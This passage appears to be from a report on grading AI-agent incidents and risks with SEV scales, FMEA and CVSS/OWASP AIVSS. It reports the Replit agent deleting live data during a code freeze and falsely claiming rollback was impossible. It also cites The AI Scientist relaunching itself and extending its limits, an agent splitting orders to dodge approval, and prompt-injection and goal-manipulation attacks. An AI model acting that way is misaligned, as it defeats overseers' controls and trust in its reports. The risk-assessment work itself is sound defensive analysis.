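The top level covers harm that has already happened, while P1 covers a failed control, whether or not harm followed. A scale that includes both can grade events that an ordinary SEV scale would miss. If the employee at Meta had ignored the forum post, the agent's unapproved publication would still have been a P1 or a P2.

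The ladder also produces odd rankings, because P0 has no minimum size. If a fraudster tests a hidden instruction on the shop's refund agent and receives €5, that is an unauthorised payment and so a P0. A kill switch that fails on an agent with access to a million accounts is only a P1 until the agent harms someone, though most engineers would surely want to hear about it first.

The prescribed response to a P0 is also heavy. Staff must stop the agent with its kill switch, cut it off from all network communication, preserve the logs and notify the legal department within an hour. If every duplicate refund counted as an unauthorised payment, the shop would have to do this about twenty times a month. The instructions for P1 are inconsistent. In the workflow diagram, staff use the kill switch, but in the detailed steps they only disable the affected rule or tool and, where possible, switch the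 agent to read-only. The diagram's advice is useless if the incident is a failed kill switch.

### The Replit deletion on both scales

Under Microsoft's definition, the Replit agent's deletion of live data is a P0 from the first minute because an agent had harmed a system. It remains a P0 after the rollback because the definition covers harm the agent "caused" as well as harm in progress. On an ordinary scale, the incident starts at SEV 1 and is downgraded once the data is restored.

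Under Facebook's high-watermark rule, restoring the database would not justify lowering the SEV level, because it is only progress with the repair. But the data had been recoverable all along, so the original belief that it was permanently lost was false. Correcting a factual error is arguably different from recording progress, and a company that adopts the rule should state whether such a correction can lower the level.

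The table applies Atlassian's definitions and Microsoft's to the cases so far.

| Event | Atlassian's scale | Microsoft's scale |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent pays €80 twice | SEV 3 | P0, if the second payment counts as unauthorised |
| Bad forum advice exposes data at Meta | SEV 1 | P0 if the agent caused the exposure, otherwise P1 or P2 |
| Kiro deletes an AWS environment | SEV 2 | P0 on the Financial Times' account, unclear on Amazon's |
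| The Replit agent deletes live data | SEV 1, later SEV 2 or 3 | P0 throughout |
| The Replit agent breaks the freeze again, with no reported damage | None | P1 |

Several of Microsoft's grades depend on what caused the incident, unlike Atlassian's. Meta and Amazon both blame a person or an access setting, and a responder who accepted that explanation would choose a lower P level or might not open an agent incident at all. The SEV level is the same whoever was at fault, which makes it harder for a company to argue for a lower grade, but for the same reason the level gives no information about the agent.

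Microsoft's nine categories recover some of that information. One covers unauthorised actions by an agent, and another covers the circumvention of a deterministic policy, meaning a rule that software enforces. The Replit deletion belongs in the first because the code freeze was an instruction in the conversation and no software enforced it.

### Slimmon's case for grading complexity

In a 2025 blog post, *Incident SEV scales are a waste of time*, the engineer Dan Slimmon argues that SEV levels based on impact do little for the people responding, and that the complexity of the response is a better basis. Responders have to decide how many people to involve and how to organise them, and the size of the loss is a poor guide to either.

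*Incident Typing*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sorts incidents into five types by complexity, from Type 5, the least complex, to Type 1, the most. Officials use the type to decide what resources an incident needs and whether to order an Incident Management Team, a ready-made group of commanders and staff.

Agent failures give this argument some support. The Replit deletion looked catastrophic, yet a single rollback repaired it. The same agent also created records of 4,000 fictional people, which interrupted nothing and would rank very low on an impact scale. But if such records were in a live customer database, separating them from real ones could occupy several people for days. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring applications, likewise says that a "ticking time bomb" that has not affected any customer can take engineers more work than a higher-severity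 incident that needs only a rollback.

Complexity is harder to judge early. An engineer can see errors spreading from one region to two, but usually has to attempt the repair to learn how hard it is. Judging complexity is even harder when the evidence comes from the agent itself. The Replit agent falsely claimed that no rollback was possible, which made a simple repair look impossible, so a complexity grade given that day would have been as wrong as the SEV 1 grade.

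People other than the responders also need the grade. If closing the exposure at Meta took one change to permissions, the incident was a Type 5 by FEMA's logic. That grade is sensible guidance for engineers, but it would be a strange way to describe the incident to the users whose data was open for two hours. Slimmon's proposal works best as a way to organise the response and is much weaker as a replacement for a measure of impact.

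### Reasons to keep SEV levels

The main reason to use existing SEV levels for agent incidents is speed. Atlassian argues that teams without well-defined levels waste vital time on definitions and explanations. Surfing Complexity calls severity a "stickier concept than most people realize" but accepts it as useful shorthand during a response. Companies that run agents already have on-call rotas and alerts, and their responders are used to SEV levels. A separate agent scale would have to be considerably better to justify teaching everyone a second set of terms, particularly as responders may not know for the first hour whether an agent was involved.

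SEV levels also get managers' attention. Treadwell turned Amazon's normally optional weekly technology meeting into a "deep dive" and asked staff to attend. Amazon disputes much of the reporting about AI, but its engineers did discuss the outages.

Rootly warns that at some companies the SEV 0 label, one level above SEV 1, can by itself bring press coverage, investors' questions and damage to reputation. Meta's SEV 1 made headlines after it leaked. Managers who expect such coverage have a motive to choose the lower of two plausible levels, and the motive is probably stronger when the incident involves an AI agent.

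SEV levels also hinder learning when they determine how thoroughly an incident is reviewed. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What does the term severity mean* criticises companies that tie the depth of a review to customer impact, since this implies that there is little to learn from an incident that hurt no customer. That would be a bad rule for agents, because the same behaviour can cause a harmless deletion or a ruinous one, depending on the agent's permissions. Surfing Complexity suggests rating an incident's learning potential separately, but concedes that someone has to assign that rating before the investigation that would show what there is to learn.

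Amazon's handling of the December outage is a good precedent, whatever the outage's true cause. Amazon said the impact was slight, but it still reviewed the event and now requires peer review for access to production systems.

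## Failure mode and effects analysis and the risk priority number

Amazon began requiring peer review for production access only after an outage. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding, before anything goes wrong, where such checks are needed.

### The procedure

The car industry's current version of failure mode and effects analysis has seven steps. PTC, which sells engineering software, lists them as planning, structure analysis, functional analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation.

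In planning, the team decides what it is analysing. For an agent, the team records the model version, the prompt, the tools and their permissions, because a different combination may fail differently. Structure analysis divides the system into parts, which for the refund agent are the incoming email, the language model, the order lookup, the payment tool and the reply. Functional analysis defines each part's job, such as paying each approved refund exactly once. In failure analysis, the team works out how each job could go wrong and links the cause to the failure mode and its effect. For example, the payment tool is slow to confirm (cause), so the agent pays again (failure mode) and the shop loses €80 (effect).

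In risk analysis, the team notes the controls it already has, rates each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection, and multiplies the ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

It can be as low as 1 and as high as 1,000.

On the detection scale, a higher score means a failure is harder to detect. O'Reilly's *FMEA Severity, Occurrence, Detection Tables* gives a 1 to a failure that the team always detects and a 10 to one that it never detects. An engineer who assumes that a high score means good detection, and enters a 9 instead of a 2, will make the RPN four and a half times too high. O'Reilly also lets each team decide what its numbers mean, so a 6 at one company may not match a 6 at another. Two people on the same team may also score the same failure differently.

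Optimisation is the step in which the team acts on the ratings. In the *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) from VDA QMC, the quality-management arm of the German car industry's association, this step includes naming who is responsible for each action, setting deadlines and confirming that the action worked. The team then rates the failure mode again. According to a quick-reference guide, *FMEA* (1997), severity will probably stay the same unless the repair eliminates the failure mode. The guide recommends better detection as the last option, after removing causes and making the failure rarer.

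### Two rows for the refund agent

Suppose that the order lookup reaches the shop's database through a login that can also delete records. Nobody intended this, but the agent could therefore delete the customer ledger, the record of what each customer has bought, paid and received back. The shop's sheet might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
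| Pays again after a timeout | No confirmation arrives in time | Loss of about €80 each time | Monthly comparison with bank statements | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |
| Deletes the customer ledger | The lookup login can delete records | Loss of all customer accounts | An instruction in the prompt | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |

The severity ratings need some adaptation. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a scale for manufacturing processes, gives ratings of 4 to 6 to failures that make the customer uncomfortable or annoyed. A customer who receives €80 twice may be happy about it, even though the shop loses money. The shop therefore has to base its scale on its own losses as well as its customers' complaints. A 6 might mean a recurring loss that staff have to chase, and a 10 a loss that could close the business.

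The occurrence rating of 4 represents the rate in the earlier invented figures, one refund in 500. The ledger's rating of 2 means only that the design allows the deletion and that nobody has seen it happen. Detection is 7 in both rows. It covers only checks that work before the harm, so it doesn't matter that staff would notice a missing ledger within minutes. The only safeguard against the deletion is a sentence in a prompt.

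By RPN, the shop should fix the double payments first. This ranking is hard to defend, because the shop could survive losing €1,600 a month for some time but perhaps not losing every customer account. Multiplication gives the three ratings equal weight, so a fairly frequent nuisance can outrank a rare disaster. A small change in one rating can also reverse the order: if the team had rated the occurrence of double payments at 3 instead of 4, their RPN would have been 126 and the ledger would have come first. The discussion of averaging severity scores covers the RPN's other arithmetical faults.

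Both failures have simple repairs. If the shop attaches a unique reference to each refund, the payment provider can reject a repeat, and the occurrence rating might fall to 1. The RPN would then be 42, with severity still at 6. Giving the lookup a read-only login would remove the ledger deletion from the sheet.

### Action Priority

The car industry has since dropped the RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, and the German association (VDA) published a joint handbook in 2019 that uses a rating called Action Priority instead. VDA QMC says Action Priority replaces the RPN, although Relyence, which sells FMEA software, calls it a "replacement or adjunct". AIAG and VDA's slides about the handbook (2019) show that several quite different combinations of ratings can produce the same RPN, such as 80.

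Action Priority uses the same three ratings but doesn't multiply them. AIAG and VDA put all 1,000 combinations into one table and assigned each a High, Medium or Low priority, giving most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. According to Relyence, a High means the team must either recommend an action or document why its current controls are acceptable. The priority guides what the team does next and doesn't measure how large the risk is.

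Under this weighting, the ledger deletion (10, 2, 7) should receive a High priority and the double payment (6, 4, 7) a Medium, which reverses the RPN's order. The weighting alone makes this reversal very likely but not certain, because a severity of 10 can still receive a lower priority if the failure is rare enough or the checks are good enough. A team should confirm both ratings in the handbook before relying on them. A reversal would be an improvement, because the shop would start with the failure that could ruin it.

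AIAG (2020) states in an errata sheet that if a team takes no action, neither the risk of failure nor the Action Priority changes.

Action Priority changes how a team combines the ratings, but the team still has to assign them. For an agent, occurrence and detection are both hard to rate.

### Occurrence when the agent keeps changing

An occurrence rating assumes a stable failure rate. This is reasonable for a car part, because its design is settled before production and engineers can test it and rate it with some confidence. According to AIAG's errata sheet, occurrence can drop as a result of such validation. An agent's failure rate may change after it is rated, because the company can edit the prompt at any time and its supplier can replace the model.

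Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, that if the wording of the prompt changes or the agent gains a new tool, the tester is effectively testing a different agent. On that view, whenever someone edits the prompt, the shop's rating of 4 no longer applies, and the retesting that Pan and colleagues advise has to produce a new one.

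Measuring the rate again from scratch takes many test runs. Suppose the shop rewrites the prompt and runs 300 test refunds without a double payment. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the rate is below about one in 100, five times the old rate of one in 500. Showing that the new agent is no worse than the old one would take about 1,500 runs without a failure.

Splitting the failure rate into a part that depends on the agent and a part that doesn't reduces the testing needed. Suppose the payment tool times out on one refund in 100, and the agent pays again after one timeout in five, giving one double payment in 500 refunds. The timeouts come from the payment provider and don't depend on the prompt, so after each prompt edit the shop only has to simulate timeouts and count how often the agent pays again. If it does so in 20 of 100 simulated timeouts, the true share is probably between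 13% and 29%, or one double payment in roughly every 350 to 750 refunds. That is precise enough for a ten-step scale. Pan and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing tool faults in this way because random testing may rarely produce the conditions that matter most.

The same method doesn't work for the ledger, because nobody knows what would prompt the agent to delete it, so the rating of 2 is a guess. Reid and colleagues warn against treating the absence of failures in a simulation as evidence that there are none, and prefer deliberately trying to provoke rare failures. They also suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences from real use. A factor of five would turn a rate of one in 500 into one in 100, which might raise the rating by a point or two. They advise larger factors for more complex settings but don't say how large, so the result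 depends partly on the judgement of whoever picks the factor.

An occurrence rating for an agent is therefore usable when the team can trigger the cause and repeat the test, and records which version of the agent the rating applies to. For rare failures without a known trigger, the rating mostly reflects how worried the team is.

### Detection when the output looks right

AIAG's errata sheet also revises the description of a detection rating of 7. One version describes a proven test run so late that a failure may delay production, and the other describes an unproven test run early enough to change the production tools. Both versions base the rating on whether the test method is proven and when the test takes place. A team rating an agent could apply the same criteria by naming the specific check and stating whether anyone has shown that it catches this failure and whether it runs before the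 money is sent.

Pan and colleagues propose measuring the proportion of unsafe actions that controls intercept before the actions affect anything outside the system, which fits the detection rating well. The shop could plant 100 improper refunds in a test environment and count how many its checks stop. If they stop 30, a detection rating of 7 would be reasonable.

Agents cause trouble here because many of their failures look like good work. In a double payment, each payment is valid on its own, the confirmations are genuine and the reply to the customer is correct. A simple rule can catch this by comparing order numbers. It is much harder to catch an agent that breaks the shop's policy by refunding €300 for a coat the customer has worn all winter. The amount, the account and the reply are all normal. To find the mistake, a checker would have to read the email and the policy and decide the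 case again, which is the work the shop gave to the agent.

Many companies would give that job to a second language model. Reid and colleagues point out that such a judge is faster and cheaper than human reviewers but has the usual weaknesses of language models. They advise companies to compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers, and to repeat the comparison whenever the task or the underlying model changes. The detection rating therefore needs to be reviewed after those changes too.

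A judge built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that engineers shouldn't multiply the reliabilities of such agents as if their failures were independent. If the shop's agent and its checker each miss one improper refund in ten, both may miss far more than one in a hundred.

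An agent's written reasoning is a weak check, much as the Replit agent's confession was weak evidence. Reid and colleagues observe that the reasoning may not reflect the process behind the action, and that the action sometimes plainly contradicts it.

### Whether the list can be complete

A team can only rate the failure modes it has thought of. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, explain why this is a serious problem for the standard way of calculating risk. If event *i* happens f times a year and costs c each time, the total risk is

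R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

summed over every adverse event. The sum is correct only if the list of events is complete, and Gutfraind and Bier argue that nobody can produce a complete list for systems as new and complex as those built on language models, particularly when attackers adapt.

An FMEA also begins with a list of failure modes, but they still recommend it, in the extended form that adds a criticality analysis, as one of the methods that remain useful when data are poor. This is consistent, because a shop that forgets a row can still repair the failures in the other rows. However, it cannot add up the rows to get the agent's total risk, or claim that no severe failure remains. A forgotten failure mode also gets no priority, however severe it is.

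How complete a list of failure modes can be depends on the agent's tools. The payment tool accepts an order, an account and an amount, so a team can list nearly everything that could go wrong with it: a refund that is too large, too small, sent twice, sent to the wrong person, sent without authority or never sent. The reply to the customer is free text, so a team can't write a comparable list of the false promises an agent could make in it.

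Failures are harder still to list in advance for agents that write and run code. Reid and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, an agent built to run machine-learning experiments. In one run it wrote code that relaunched itself until someone had to intervene. In another it saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage, and when some experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to extend the limit. Few engineers would have listed all three failures beforehand, although each was obvious once it had happened. Reid and colleagues comment that AI failures are often easier to spot in testing than to anticipate in design.

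They recommend controlling what an agent can do rather than what it thinks, and an FMEA can do the same. A team that starts with the login's permissions will immediately add a row for deleting the ledger, without needing to know why the agent would do it. If the team starts with the model's possible errors instead, it may never think of the deletion, because that requires an odd chain of mistakes.

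### Two ready-made lists

Two publications offer lists that a team can start from. Pan and colleagues' AI-FMEA covers 12 failure modes, from data drift to agents escaping a test environment. Reid and colleagues do not mention FMEA in their report, but they cover many of the same problems for organisations that run several agents together.

| | Pan and colleagues | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
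| Failure modes | 12, for AI systems in general | 6, for groups of agents in one organisation |
| Given for each | Level, causes, warning signs and controls | Mechanism, invented example and ways to test for it |
| Severity | No ratings | Left to each organisation |
| Occurrence | No ratings | Methods for estimating likelihood |
| Detection | Warning signs, without ratings | Log analysis, simulations and model judges |

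Neither list includes an RPN or a ranking. That is reasonable for a general list, since severity depends on what each agent is allowed to do, but it leaves the scoring and ranking, the hardest part of the work, still to be done.

Both of the refund agent's rows fit into the AI-FMEA. Paying twice is a tool failure, for which Pan and colleagues list timeouts as a cause and a spike in tool errors as a warning sign. But a single slow payment is not a spike, so the shop would still need its own check for duplicates. Deleting the ledger is an unsafe action, and the controls listed for it fit well: minimal permissions, an independent gate before each action, confirmation and rollback.

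Reid and colleagues add failures that arise between agents, which a row-by-row sheet tends to miss. In one of their invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent reorganises the factory and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The company commits millions before anyone notices, but an FMEA of the forecasting agent alone might give the misread chart a severity of 4.

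In another example, the finance chief must approve orders above $10,000, and an inventory agent avoids this rule by splitting larger orders into purchases of $9,999. An FMEA sheet would have listed the approval rule as an existing control, which would have improved the ratings. A €50 cap on automatic refunds would have the same weakness if the agent could send several refunds for one order.

Reid and colleagues leave the severity rating to the user but supply questions to guide it: how far the harm spreads, how fast it grows, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it sets off other failures. Reversibility matters most for the ledger. If the shop had a recent, tested backup, the rating might drop from 10 to 5.

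### Routing an agent's alerts by severity

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, applied FMEA to a running system instead of a design. They graded the alerts, or "findings", that monitoring software raised about an agent, and used the grades to decide which ones a person should see.

Boston and colleagues adapted their scale from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, which defines four severity categories in terms of deaths, injuries, environmental damage and financial loss. They kept the category names but redefined them in terms of the agent's work.

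| Level | Definition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is no longer trustworthy | Stop automated processing and escalate |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Results are degraded but usable | Periodic sampling |
| L4, negligible | Minimal effect on operations | Automatic handling, or none for now |

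The agent's task was a standard audit procedure that includes looking for a company's unrecorded debts. The researchers generated ten documents for each of 120 fictional manufacturers. For 100 companies, they ran the system on a clean set and on a set with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier. For the other 20, they ran it only on a clean set, for a total of 220 runs. They deliberately chose an unfinished system with two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents received nothing to compare.

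Eight monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules sent the 10,210 findings at L3 to automated tracking and the 243 at L2 to human reviewers, who would have had to read about 2% of the total. Boston and colleagues describe this as a 43-fold reduction in analysts' work.

The rules did reduce the number of findings, but 220 of the 243 they marked as critical gave reviewers no information about the agent. All 220 came from one monitor that raised the same alert in every run, because hidden files created by Apple's operating system had doubled the number of documents the system expected. Boston and colleagues disclose in a footnote that this was an artefact of their simulator. They calculate that without it the rules would have reduced 10,233 findings to 23, a 445-fold reduction, and they present 43-fold as the conservative figure, but a larger reduction isn't necessarily better.

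The grades are also a poor guide to individual failures, because the researchers had largely set them in advance by giving each monitor a suggested severity. All 23 of the remaining L2 findings came from a monitor preset to L2, which flagged runs that extracted unusually little information from the documents. Presetting makes the grades consistent, since a monitor always gives the same grade, but it also gives a trivial lapse and a serious one the same level if the same monitor flags them.

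Some of those 23 may have been flagged by chance. The monitor flags a run that scores more than two standard deviations below the others, and if the scores followed a normal distribution, about five of 220 equally good runs would score that low.

Boston and colleagues designed their method to combine severity with probability and exposure, which is the breadth of a failure's effects. In the experiment, the rules used severity alone because a single simulated system couldn't supply realistic values for the other two. The effect is clearest in the invoice defect, which occurred in every run and accounted for 10,057 findings. All were graded L3, so the rules sent none of them to a person. In an ordinary FMEA, the defect would have had an occurrence rating of 10. L3 also seems too low, because its definition requires usable results and the system found none of the 100 planted errors.

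The monitors couldn't find the planted errors either, because existing defects produced the same stream of alerts whether or not the documents contained a planted error. On an FMEA sheet, all five types of planted error would need a detection rating of 10. Boston and colleagues sensibly conclude that companies should repair such defects before they expect monitoring to catch mistakes in individual tasks. They limit the claim to defects that affect every document in the same way.

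The study therefore shows that preset severity levels can sort many alerts using few resources. It can't show whether the alerts that reach people are the ones that matter, because none of the alerts reflected the planted errors. Boston and colleagues predict, but have not yet tested, that repairing the invoice defect will reduce its findings from about 46 per run to nearly zero, and that the planted errors will then start to show up in the monitor that produced the 23 findings.

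## CVSS and the OWASP score for agents

In an FMEA, a malicious email and a slow payment tool are both causes of failure, but a CVSS score always describes an attack. The scorer must state how an attacker would exploit the weakness and what damage would follow. CVSS therefore suits the hidden instruction in the refund agent's inbox but not the double payment. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has built a score for AI agents, AIVSS, on top of CVSS. AIVSS raises a weakness's CVSS score according to the agent's capabilities.

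### Eleven questions about an attack

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the specification that scorers follow, has four groups of metrics. The Base group covers the properties of a weakness that stay constant. The Threat group covers those that change over time, mainly whether attackers already have a working method. The Environmental group covers a particular user's circumstances. The Supplemental group adds facts that don't affect the score, such as how easily a system recovers.

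A Base score requires answers to all eleven of its questions, according to the practitioner guide *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String*. The table lists the possible answers from Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* and applies them to the refund agent's hidden-instruction flaw.

| Question | Possible answers | Hidden instruction in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: from where can the attacker strike? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network, since anyone can send an email |
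| Attack complexity: must the attacker defeat a defence? | Low, High | Low |
| Attack requirements: must special conditions hold? | None, Present | None |
| Privileges required: what access must the attacker already have? | None, Low, High | None |
| User interaction: must someone else take part? | None, Passive, Active | None, since no employee approves refunds |
| Vulnerable system: loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | High, Low or None for each | None, High, None |
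| Subsequent systems: the same three losses elsewhere | High, Low or None for each | None for all three |

The vulnerable system is the one that contains the flaw, and subsequent systems are any others the attack harms. Integrity is High here because the attacker can make the shop pay money. These answers give a Base score of 8.7.

Scorers have to judge where the boundary between the two kinds of system lies. A scorer who treated the payment provider as a separate system would record the loss of integrity there instead, and might get a different score. Version 3.1 had a single metric for whether an attack spread, called Scope, which was widely misunderstood, according to Radical Notion's *CVSS 4.0 vs 3.1*. OWASP considers the new division the most significant change for agents, because a compromised agent often affects connected systems. OWASP tells scorers to count every system the agent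 can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and messages to other agents.

### From answers to a score

In version 3.1, each answer had a numerical value that went into an equation. In version 4.0, FIRST bases the scores on experts' comparisons of vulnerabilities. The eleven questions allow 104,976 combinations of answers, too many for experts to compare one by one, so the method sorts the answers into six sets. *CVSS v4*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how the six results form a MacroVector, a short code that determines the score.

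A CVSS library distributed by the Linux project Debian calls the six sets exploitability, complexity, vulnerable system, subsequent system, exploitation and security requirements. The last two depend on Threat and Environmental answers, which a Base score lacks, so the library assumes the worst, for example that attackers are already using the flaw.

The result is a score from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 or more Critical. Quite different attacks can receive the same score. In OWASP's examples, an attack from the internet that needs a user's active participation scores 9.4, and so does an attack on a central coordinating agent by someone on the internal network with an ordinary account.

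### How AIVSS raises the score

OWASP released version 0.8 of its AIVSS scoring system on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). OWASP argues that agents need a separate score because their capabilities multiply the damage a flaw can do. Its example is an SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a program's input, with a CVSS score of 8.0. OWASP calls this flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

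AIVSS fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The part it adds is called AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives OWASP's conditions for scores of 0 and 1, with plausible scores for the refund agent.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Refund agent |
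|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human is always in the loop | The agent commits actions in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | Tools are read-only or absent | Tools are broad and powerful | 0.5 |
| Language | Only structured inputs control it | Ordinary language drives its actions | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its environment drive decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely and guards are weak | 1 |
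| Opacity | Logs allow full tracing | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It keeps no memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 0 |
| Identity | It has one fixed account | It can take on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It works in a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its tools or control flow, or run code it writes | 0 |

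The refund agent's factor sum is 4.5. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) if mitigations are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

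With both defaults, the hidden-instruction flaw's score rises by 1.3 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 0.57, from 8.7 to 9.3, which moves it from High to Critical.

### Two of OWASP's examples

In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent that is open to the public. The agent has access to internal code-generation tools and uses them to infect the company's systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9.0, because every factor scores 1 except persistence and self-modification, which score 0.5. The gap is 0.6, so

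AARS = 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 ≈ 0.52

and the AIVSS score is 9.9. The agent's capabilities could hardly have changed the result, since the most they could add was 0.6.

In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, an attacker talks to an online assistant over a long period and gradually changes its goal, until it gives inaccurate results without setting off any monitoring. The CVSS score is only 2.1. Language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification each score 1 and autonomy scores 0.5, for a factor sum of 6.5. Then

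AARS = 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98

and the AIVSS score is 7.1, so a Low flaw has become a High one. OWASP concludes that in such cases the company should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw, for example by limiting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. This is sensible advice for manipulation through language, because nobody can fully patch a model against it.

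However, the 2.1 depends on OWASP's doubtful choice to mark user interaction as Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". *Anatomy of a CVSS v4.0 Vector String* says None means that the attacker acts alone, which fits this attacker well. With None, the CVSS score would be about 6.3 and the AIVSS score 8.6. The five-point rise would shrink by more than half, and the flaw would look more serious than OWASP's figures suggest.

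The tool-misuse attacker also appears to act alone. If so, the flaw gets the worst possible answer to every CVSS question and scores 10.0, and AIVSS cannot raise that score however capable the agent is.

### What the factors can separate

OWASP defines the factors as characteristics of the agent, so two flaws in the same agent should have the same factor sum. Suppose the refund agent also has a minor leak, in which a cleverly worded email makes it reveal whether a stranger has placed an order. The leak's CVSS score would be 6.9. The factor sum is again 4.5, so its AIVSS score is 8.3. The leak is one point below the hidden instruction on AIVSS, compared with 1.8 points on CVSS, and both flaws have moved up a severity band.

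This happens for any pair of flaws in one agent. If the threat multiplier is also the same and the mitigation factor has its default value of 1, the formula reduces to

AIVSS = 10k + (1 − k) × CVSS, where k = (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier.

A higher CVSS score therefore always gives a higher AIVSS score before rounding, though the differences between flaws shrink. A lower mitigation factor, if it is the same for every flaw, reduces all the scores in proportion and keeps their order. For the agent in the tool-misuse example, k is 0.873 without mitigation, so any flaw with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more becomes Critical. The goal-manipulation flaw, at 2.1, would score 9.0 in that agent. AIVSS would not help a company with one powerful agent and twenty flaws decide which to repair first.

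AIVSS is more useful for comparing the same flaw in different agents. A CVSS 5.3 flaw scores 5.8 in an agent with a factor sum of 1 and 8.3 in one with a factor sum of 6.5. A CVSS Base score alone can't show that difference, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adding Threat and Environmental answers so that the result fits a particular deployment. The advantage of AIVSS is that it lists agent features a scorer might otherwise overlook.

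In its ten worked examples, OWASP doesn't always treat the factors as characteristics of the agent. The goal-manipulation assistant scores 0 for tools because no tool access is "relevant" to the scenario. In the impersonation example, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive. Opacity scores 1 because the deception is hard to detect, although the rubric defines opacity by the agent's logs.

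The severity band can depend on whether factors are scored by their part in the failure or by the agent's general traits. In one OWASP example, a programming error leaves gaps in the logs of several agents running in parallel. OWASP scores language and context at 0 because neither plays a part in the error, which gives a factor sum of 6.5 and an AIVSS score of 8.3. If those agents take instructions in ordinary language and act on broad context, the rubric would score both factors at 1, raising the factor sum to 8.5 and the AIVSS score to 9.2, which is Critical.

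All ten factors also have equal weight. OWASP provides a table of which factors matter most for each type of risk (autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse), but the formula doesn't use it. Some capabilities count twice, because a scorer who follows OWASP's instructions includes the systems an agent can reach in the CVSS answers and then scores the agent's tools and links to other agents as factors.

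The ten examples show how little separation remains at the top of the scale.

| Band | Examples by CVSS score | Examples by AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores and tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent. By that rule, seven of the ten examples are tied for first place. OWASP also says that the method can significantly reorder flaws compared with CVSS, but only one pair of examples changes places. The score for cascading failures between agents rises from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtakes the score for impersonation, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. The factor sums of all ten examples lie between 6.5 and 9.5, which limits the reordering. A company with both simple and powerful agents would see more.

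### Mitigation and the floor

A flaw's final score can fall below its CVSS score unless the mitigation factor is close to 1, although OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". With strong mitigation, the tool-misuse flaw's score falls from 9.9 to 6.6, almost three points below its CVSS score. Since no score can exceed 10 before mitigation, strong mitigation limits every flaw to 6.7, which is Medium, and partial mitigation limits it to 8.3, which is too low to be Critical.

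A score can reasonably fall below the CVSS Base score, because the Base score deliberately ignores the user's defences and companies are right to give credit for good ones. The weakness is that the reduction is the same whatever the mitigation prevents. A filter that stops most malicious instructions and a rule that stops all payments above €50 both take a third off the score, if both are validated and enforceable. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and says it reached the figure by consensus and will adjust it as companies report results.

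The definition of partial mitigation is also generous, because it includes mitigations that nobody has tested or that the company can't reliably enforce. Adding an untested filter could therefore lower the tool-misuse flaw's score from 9.9 to 8.2 and move it out of the Critical band.

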